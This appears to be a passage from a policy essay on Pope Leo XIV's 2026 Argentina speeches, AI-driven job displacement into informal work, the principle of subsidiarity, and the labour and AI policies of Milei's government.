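Here F is the amount of formal goods people consume, I is the amount of informal goods, k is a constant, and η (eta) measures how easily customers switch between formal and informal goods. Suppose newcomers increase informal output by 10% while formal output stays the same. If customers do not switch easily, with η at 0.5, the price of informal goods falls by about 17%. Total informal takings then fall by about 9% and are shared among more people. If customers switch easily, with η at 2, the price falls by only about 5% and total takings rise, but each worker still earns less than before.

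If AI also raised formal output by 10%, so that people had more to spend, the price of informal work in this example would not fall. A street vendor's prospects therefore depend both on how many new competitors AI creates and on whether it makes her customers richer.

This is a simulation, and some of its simplifying assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes that workers move freely between formal and informal jobs and earn the same in both, but informal workers in Argentina usually earn much less. The model also has a single representative household, so it can't show how gains and losses would be divided between, for example, an office worker and a waste picker.

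The evidence for each part of the path is uneven:

- That AI displaces formal workers has some support from the United States, but almost none from Argentina.
- That displaced workers move into informal jobs has some support from the past. Ciaschi and colleagues cite studies of earlier automation in Argentina and Brazil in which informality acted as a buffer, and tens of thousands of people took up waste picking around the 2001 crisis. Neither case involved AI.
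- That AI has lowered informal earnings in this way has no direct evidence so far.

AI could also push people into informal work indirectly. For example, a dismissed call-centre agent might take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, who then starts delivering meals, leaving existing riders with fewer orders. This effect would be hard to detect because no single employer or machine would appear to have harmed those riders.

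Ciaschi and colleagues simulated the effect on incomes if AI displaced exposed workers, and found only modest increases in poverty and inequality. But they deliberately counted only first-order effects, meaning the losses to the displaced workers themselves. They did not include indirect effects, such as the income a street vendor may lose when displaced workers start selling nearby. Their result is therefore less reassuring for members of popular movements than for the country as a whole.

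INDEC interviews the same households in several quarters, so researchers could get better evidence by following people who leave formal jobs highly exposed to AI and counting how many turn to informal work. They could also check whether earnings fall faster in the trades and cities that receive the most newcomers. The survey data would not show whether AI had caused a particular person to lose their job, but comparing more and less exposed occupations would help.

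The risk also differs among the people Leo named. A dismissed bank clerk can't easily become a peasant, because farming requires land, or compete with a skilled weaver, but she can start collecting cardboard or selling on the street the next day. Waste pickers are the most vulnerable of the three groups to crowding, because newcomers compete for the same rubbish on the same streets. They are also vulnerable to policies unrelated to AI. In January 2025 the government made it easier to import recyclable scrap, and the waste pickers' federation objected that this would lower the price of what its members collect.

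## Who should act: the State, employers, unions and local organisations

Nobody in Leo's audience could deal with the risks of automation alone. Employers decide whether to automate, unions can bargain over the terms, and the State writes the law on dismissals and supports unemployed people. If that support fails, many of them end up competing with members of the popular movements. Leo used the principle of subsidiarity to divide responsibility among these groups.

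### Subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo anno*

Pius XI set out the principle in *Quadragesimo anno*, his encyclical of May 1931 for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. He thought that the guilds and other associations that once stood between individuals and the government had almost disappeared, leaving the State with more tasks than it could do well. He was also in conflict with Mussolini, whose government was closing Catholic youth groups that spring.

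He wrote that it is wrong to take from individuals tasks they can do themselves, and unjust to give a larger body tasks a smaller one can do. The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help. He argued that larger bodies exist to help their members and never to "destroy and absorb them".

Pius XI also accepted that conditions change, and that only large organisations can now do many things that small ones used to do. He expected a State with fewer minor duties to be more effective at the tasks that only it can perform. In practice, the principle amounts to three steps:

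1. If people can do something themselves, larger bodies should leave them to it.
2. If they could do it with money, training or legal recognition, larger bodies should provide that help.
3. If they couldn't do it even with help, a larger body should do it for them.

A minimal State, which provides only police, courts and defence, stops after step 1. Decentralisation is also different, because it moves tasks from national to local government and may leave citizens with no more say than before.

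Suppose a community kitchen feeds 200 people until food prices rise and it can afford only 120 meals. A minimal State would leave the cooks to look for donors. A decentralising government might hand the kitchen to the municipality, which could replace the cooks with its own employees. Under subsidiarity, a public authority would pay for the other 80 meals, check that people received them, and leave the cooks in charge. If national inflation caused the problem, only the central government could solve it, so subsidiarity can also be a reason to centralise.

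The weakness of subsidiarity is that people disagree about what a smaller body can do. An official can overstate what a community kitchen can manage alone in order to save money, or understate it in order to take control. Since the principle makes the decision depend on the kitchen's capacity, officials need evidence of that capacity to apply it.

### How Leo applied the principle

Kathpress reports that Leo said the State need not do everything itself, but should encourage the work of families, local authorities, social groups and movements, and take on what they can't do. Quoted without the rest, the first part could be mistaken for support for Milei.

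He also applied the principle to business, saying that neither the State nor big corporations should absorb what local communities and intermediate groups can do, and that both should support them. Pius XI had already complained of economic power in the hands of a few. But a company, unlike the State, has no general authority over a neighbourhood, so its duties to one are less obvious. For example, a supermarket that attracts a corner shop's customers with lower prices is competing with the shop rather than absorbing its work.

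Leo's rule makes more sense where a company controls something that smaller groups need. For instance, a waste company that wins a city's whole recycling contract could shut out the cooperatives that already do the work, or it could buy sorted material from them. The city could require such purchases in the contract, so that both the State and the company would support the cooperatives.

### What he asked of the State

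Leo wanted stable policies that favour full employment and social inclusion. El Pregonero quotes him as saying that the economy, the market and the State should work together, each in a subsidiary role, towards a "just redistribution of opportunities". That phrase covers schooling, credit and training as well as taxes and benefits. Beldyk (2026) also reports that Leo considered the State's role irreplaceable, in *El trasfondo del mensaje del PAPA sobre el TRABAJO*, published in the financial daily El Cronista.

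Economists usually say an economy has full employment when almost everyone who wants a job at the going wage can find one fairly quickly. In Argentina this is a poor target by itself, because informal work counts as employment. *León XIV, en la Argentina* (2026), an essay in the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación, quotes Leo as thinking of people who struggle to meet their household's needs "even while working". A government that took him seriously would therefore have to consider pay and contracts as well as the unemployment rate.

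Argentina also needs "stable" policies, because new governments often reverse the previous government's rules on taxes, imports and labour. But the word does not imply a particular economic programme. A government could pursue full employment through public works or lower payroll taxes, and Leo did not choose between them.

In a speech of about 15 minutes, Leo said that technology must be subject to ethics and that public authorities should act. He did not propose a particular rule on AI or say whether authorities should tax automation, require firms to consult unions or ban certain uses.

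Argentina's data protection law of 2000 already reflects Pope Leo's concern about algorithms. It forbids courts and public agencies to judge a person's conduct based solely on an automated profile. Congress could extend this rule to private employers, so that a delivery company would need a person to review the case before closing a rider's account. This might let a rider keep his account after a mistake, but it would not protect him if the company replaced him with a drone. Dealing with job losses would take other measures, such as advance notice, retraining or support for people who lose their jobs.

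### Enrique Shaw's example to employers

Leo asked employers to treat property and capital as having a social function, which follows from the social mortgage. This principle has some basis in Argentine law, because the American Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank there, lets legislation subordinate the use of property to the interest of society. Lejtman reports that Leo also called for socially responsible investment.

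Enrique Shaw (1921–1962), Leo's model employer, left the navy to work for Rigolleau, a large glassmaker south of Buenos Aires, and became its managing director. In 1952 he founded an association of Christian business leaders. He supported just wages and workers' training, and Leo said Shaw's life shows that "one can be both an entrepreneur and a saint" (Catholic News Agency, 2025).

In Buenos Aires, Leo described Shaw almost word for word as he had in his message to Argentine industrialists a year earlier. In that message, *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants* (Leo XIV, 2025), he had also praised Shaw's transparency as a leader. Employers and union leaders were now hearing this standard together, so a union could hold an employer to it.

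Shaw's best-known test came around 1961, when business was poor and Rigolleau's new American shareholders wanted to dismiss about 1,200 workers. According to his admirers, Shaw threatened to resign if the company dismissed anyone, and drew up a plan to keep the workers until sales recovered. Nobody lost their job. When he later needed blood transfusions for cancer, about 260 of the workers offered to donate.

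The story supports Leo's view that a manager can choose to put workers first without ruining the company. But Shaw was dealing with a temporary fall in sales, and keeping experienced glassworkers probably saved the cost of hiring and training replacements later. If a machine can permanently do the work of 1,200 people, waiting won't bring their jobs back. An employer who followed Shaw's example would have to find them other work, retrain them or share some of the savings with them. A firm whose competitors did none of this might not be able to afford it for long, which is a reason for the law to require some of it from every firm.

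### Unions and popular movements

Leo told unions to reach precarious, informal and excluded workers and to take account of how much work is changing. Reaching these workers is hard because Argentine unions depend on members with registered jobs. The unions are funded by dues that employers deduct from wages, and many also run health schemes financed by payroll contributions, neither of which a street vendor pays.

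The interests of the two groups can also conflict. A higher wage floor helps registered shop assistants, but if shops hire fewer people as a result, some of those left out will start selling on the pavement. A union that took Leo's advice would have to take their losses into account too. It could start by offering legal advice and a place in its health scheme to people who do have an employer, such as delivery riders or garment workers whom a factory pays by the piece.

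UTEP's leaders have wanted to join the CGT, the main union federation, since they founded their union in 2019. Membership would give informal workers a voice in national wage talks, but UTEP would also have to accept decisions by unions with more money and different priorities. Subsidiarity favours an alliance in which UTEP keeps control of its own affairs.

Leo praised the movements for building community solutions and wanted others to support this work. Canales gives an example from Verónica San Martín, who described how the waste pickers organised to win their rights. Subsidiarity implies that the city was right to support their cooperatives rather than replace them.

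### The Milei government's programme

President Milei's government has changed the role of all these groups since December 2023. The table lists the legal basis for the government's main policies and its stated reasons for them.

| Policy | Legal basis and status | The government's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cuts | The government ran 2024 and 2025 on an extended 2023 budget. Congress passed its 2026 budget in December 2025. | Deficits lead the central bank to print money, which causes inflation. |
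| Deregulation | An emergency decree took effect in December 2023. The Senate rejected it in March 2024, but it stands unless both chambers do. Courts blocked its labour chapter. | Many rules protect established businesses from competition and raise prices. |
| Labour reform | Congress passed a first set of changes in the 2024 Bases Law and a broader reform in February 2026. | High dismissal costs and lawsuits discourage firms from hiring people legally. |
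| Popular economy | The government replaced the main work programme by decree in February 2024. | Organisations took advantage of the poor, so the State should pay people directly. |
| AI | By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no general AI law. Large data centres can apply for incentives under the Bases Law. | Light regulation, land and energy will attract investment. |

The spending cuts have the strongest justification. Prices rose by 211% in 2023 and by about 31% in 2025, and high inflation is especially hard on informal workers, who have no union to renegotiate their pay. If Leo's listeners want stability, falling inflation is an important part of it. But balancing the budget doesn't require these particular cuts. The government also gave up revenue by lowering taxes on agricultural exports, so it had some choice about who would bear the cost.

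The government's treatment of the popular economy partly fits subsidiarity and partly conflicts with it. The government raised the child allowance well above inflation and paid it directly to families, the smallest communities. Where organisers used benefits to force their neighbours to march, the State was right to protect those neighbours.

However, the government also withdrew help from organisations that did useful work. It stopped most food deliveries to community kitchens and said that almost half of those it had inspected did not exist. The movements disputed this, and in May 2024 a judge ordered the government to distribute about 5,000 tonnes of stored food. That year the government also cut the share of a currency tax that went to water pipes, sewers and streets in informal settlements from 9% to 0.3%. Fraud justifies closing fake kitchens, but not cutting off real ones or leaving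 neighbourhoods without sewers.

The 2026 labour reform cuts employers' payroll contributions for some new workers, creates a fund to help employers cover severance pay, limits strikes in more industries and treats app riders and drivers as independent workers. The CGT called a general strike against the reform and challenged it in court. A labour judge suspended dozens of its articles in March, and an appeals court reinstated them some weeks later while the case continued.

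The reform also gives company agreements priority over industry-wide ones. The government could defend this by citing subsidiarity, since the people in a workplace usually know it best. But 15 employees who negotiate alone with the owner may have to accept whatever he offers. If they can't protect themselves, subsidiarity also requires a larger body, such as a national union, to help them. An industry agreement that set a minimum and let each workplace add to it would fit the principle better.

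Milei and his advisers have presented Argentina as a refuge from European AI regulation. Investors who put at least $200 million into certain industries, including technology, can get lower taxes and a promise that their main tax and customs rules won't get worse for 30 years. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion, but the letter doesn't oblige anyone to build it.

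A data centre needs many workers during construction but few afterwards. The scheme requires investors to spend part of their budget with local suppliers where possible, which could spread some of the benefit. But it gives 30 years of stability to large investors, whereas Leo wanted stability for workers.

### The arrival speech and the reactions

On 8 November, with Milei present, Leo first said that the economy must serve the person. He was speaking at the Palacio Libertad, a cultural centre in Buenos Aires. La Prensa's *La economía debe estar al servicio de la persona* (2026) reports that he also told people in authority to act prudently and recognise the limits of their power. He said a nation should ask how it has failed when its young people have to leave to fulfil their dreams. That criticism applies to earlier governments at least as much as to Milei's, since young Argentines had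 been emigrating for years before he took office.

De Vedia (2026), in *El discurso completo de León XIV en el Palacio Libertad*, describes the speech as strongly political and economic. Leo asked for care with words in public debate and for respect for dissent, and his audience almost certainly connected this with President Milei, who often insults journalists and opponents. Leo also spoke about disability and universities, two areas where Congress overrode Milei's vetoes of funding laws in 2025.

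PBS News' *Pope Leo arrives in Argentina* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls Argentina by far the most politically delicate stop of the tour. Its headline says Leo told Milei that people, not the economy, should come first. Leo was stating a general principle of Catholic teaching to an audience of political and Church leaders, so the headline makes the remark sound more like a personal reprimand than it was. But he chose to state it there, and Kathpress reports that it caused controversy in Argentina. He repeated the sentence at the university the next day, to loud applause.

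In the Davos speech in which he attacked social justice, Milei had told business leaders that they were "social benefactors" and that if they made money, it was because they offered a better product at a better price. On this view, profit is evidence that a company serves people, so no separate test is needed. Leo agrees that business creates wealth but denies that profit is enough. He has the better argument, because profit measures only what customers will pay for. A factory that saves money by giving its workers unsafe machines may become more profitable without making anything better.

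The audience gave the university speech a standing ovation. Flores reports in *León XIV a empresarios sobre el desempleo* that trade unionists acknowledged the Pope's words. Moreno emphasises his support for unions, social movements and State involvement, while Beldyk reads Leo as challenging employers and unions as well as Milei. Beldyk's reading is fairer because Leo attached conditions to his praise of employers and unions.

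A week later, leaders from the CGT, UTEP and business signed a joint call to action, the clearest response from the people the Pope had addressed. Their agreement has some value in a divided country, but how much will depend on what they do about particular laws. Earlier in the year, the CGT had gone on strike against the labour reform, while the main industrial employers' association supported much of it.

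### Do lighter rules and faster automation create better jobs?

The government's case starts with small employers. Suppose a baker in La Plata is considering hiring an assistant who would bring in $1,050 a month and cost $1,000, including $800 in wages. Over two years the baker would gain $1,200. If she then had to dismiss the assistant, two months' severance would cost $1,600, leaving her $400 worse off. Hiring pays on average only if the risk of dismissal is below 75%. If every dismissal led to a lawsuit that doubled the bill, the risk would have to be below 37.5%. She might well hire nobody, or pay someone off the books.

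The old rules did not produce many good jobs either. Registered private employment grew much more slowly than the population between 2011 and 2023, so severance pay and union agreements protected a shrinking share of Argentines.

There is also a good argument for automation. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots produced 20% to 25% more within four years and increased their number of jobs by about 10%, while competitors without robots lost jobs. A country that discourages automation may therefore lose the jobs anyway, to imports from a country that doesn't.

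But jobs at the firms with robots don't show what happens to everyone else. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets across the United States and found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found no effect on total employment, because new jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, though many moved to a different occupation there. Young people lost out because there were fewer new factory jobs for them.

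Germany has stronger unions and stricter dismissal rules than the United States, so the comparison weakens the case that such rules make automation more harmful. It also shows that a country can automate heavily without making it easy to dismiss people. It doesn't prove that the rules helped, because Germany also builds many of the robots and exports much of what they make.

Argentina's experience gives little support to the idea that cheaper labour leads to many more jobs. Between 1995 and 2001 the government changed payroll taxes by different amounts in different regions. *Payroll taxes, wages and employment* (Cruces, Galiani and Kidyba, 2010) found that lower taxes raised wages somewhat but had no significant effect on employment. The Bases Law later abolished the extra compensation that employers owed people they had hired off the books, in the hope that more firms would hire legally.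 The informal share of employment has risen since, though the recession and imports may explain that.

The new severance fund would affect hiring and automation differently. A large employer pays 1% of wages into the fund and that much less to social security. A call centre with 100 workers, each earning $800 a month, would pay in $800 a month. If it replaced someone with ten years' service, it would owe her $8,000, which the fund could cover after ten months of contributions. If the AI system that replaced her saved $400 a month, the company would need 20 months to recover the severance without the fund, but would start saving at once with it.

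If the company dismissed all 100 workers at once, and each had worked there for ten years, it would owe $800,000. After two years the fund would hold $19,200, or 2.4% of that. The reform therefore makes gradual automation cheaper but does little to pay for a mass dismissal. It also makes hiring less risky for the call centre, which is what the government wants. The social security system bears much of the cost in either case.

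Lighter rules on AI itself are unlikely to make much difference to employment in the near future. Argentina had no general AI law when Goldman Sachs ranked its firms last in AI adoption, so such a law can't explain their low use. Expensive credit and a shortage of skilled staff are more likely reasons. A badly written law could still discourage foreign investors, but requiring a person to review certain dismissals would hardly decide where a company builds a data centre.

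The government is probably right that predictable dismissal costs would help small firms, and that Argentina can't protect its workers by keeping old machines. But the evidence does not support its confidence that people who lose their jobs will find better ones. A dismissed call-centre agent who becomes an app rider still has work, but the 2026 law classes her as independent, so she has lost her severance rights and her old wage.

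Denmark combines flexibility with more protection. Employers there can dismiss people fairely easily, but unemployment funds pay their members up to 90% of their previous wage, subject to a cap, for as long as two years. Most of these funds grew out of unions, and the State subsidises them, so the system also fits subsidiarity well. But it is expensive and depends on most people having a registered job. An Argentine version would need public money to cover waste pickers and street vendors. The movements could help run it, but the government would first have to trust them with public funds again, and the movements would have to accept independent audits.
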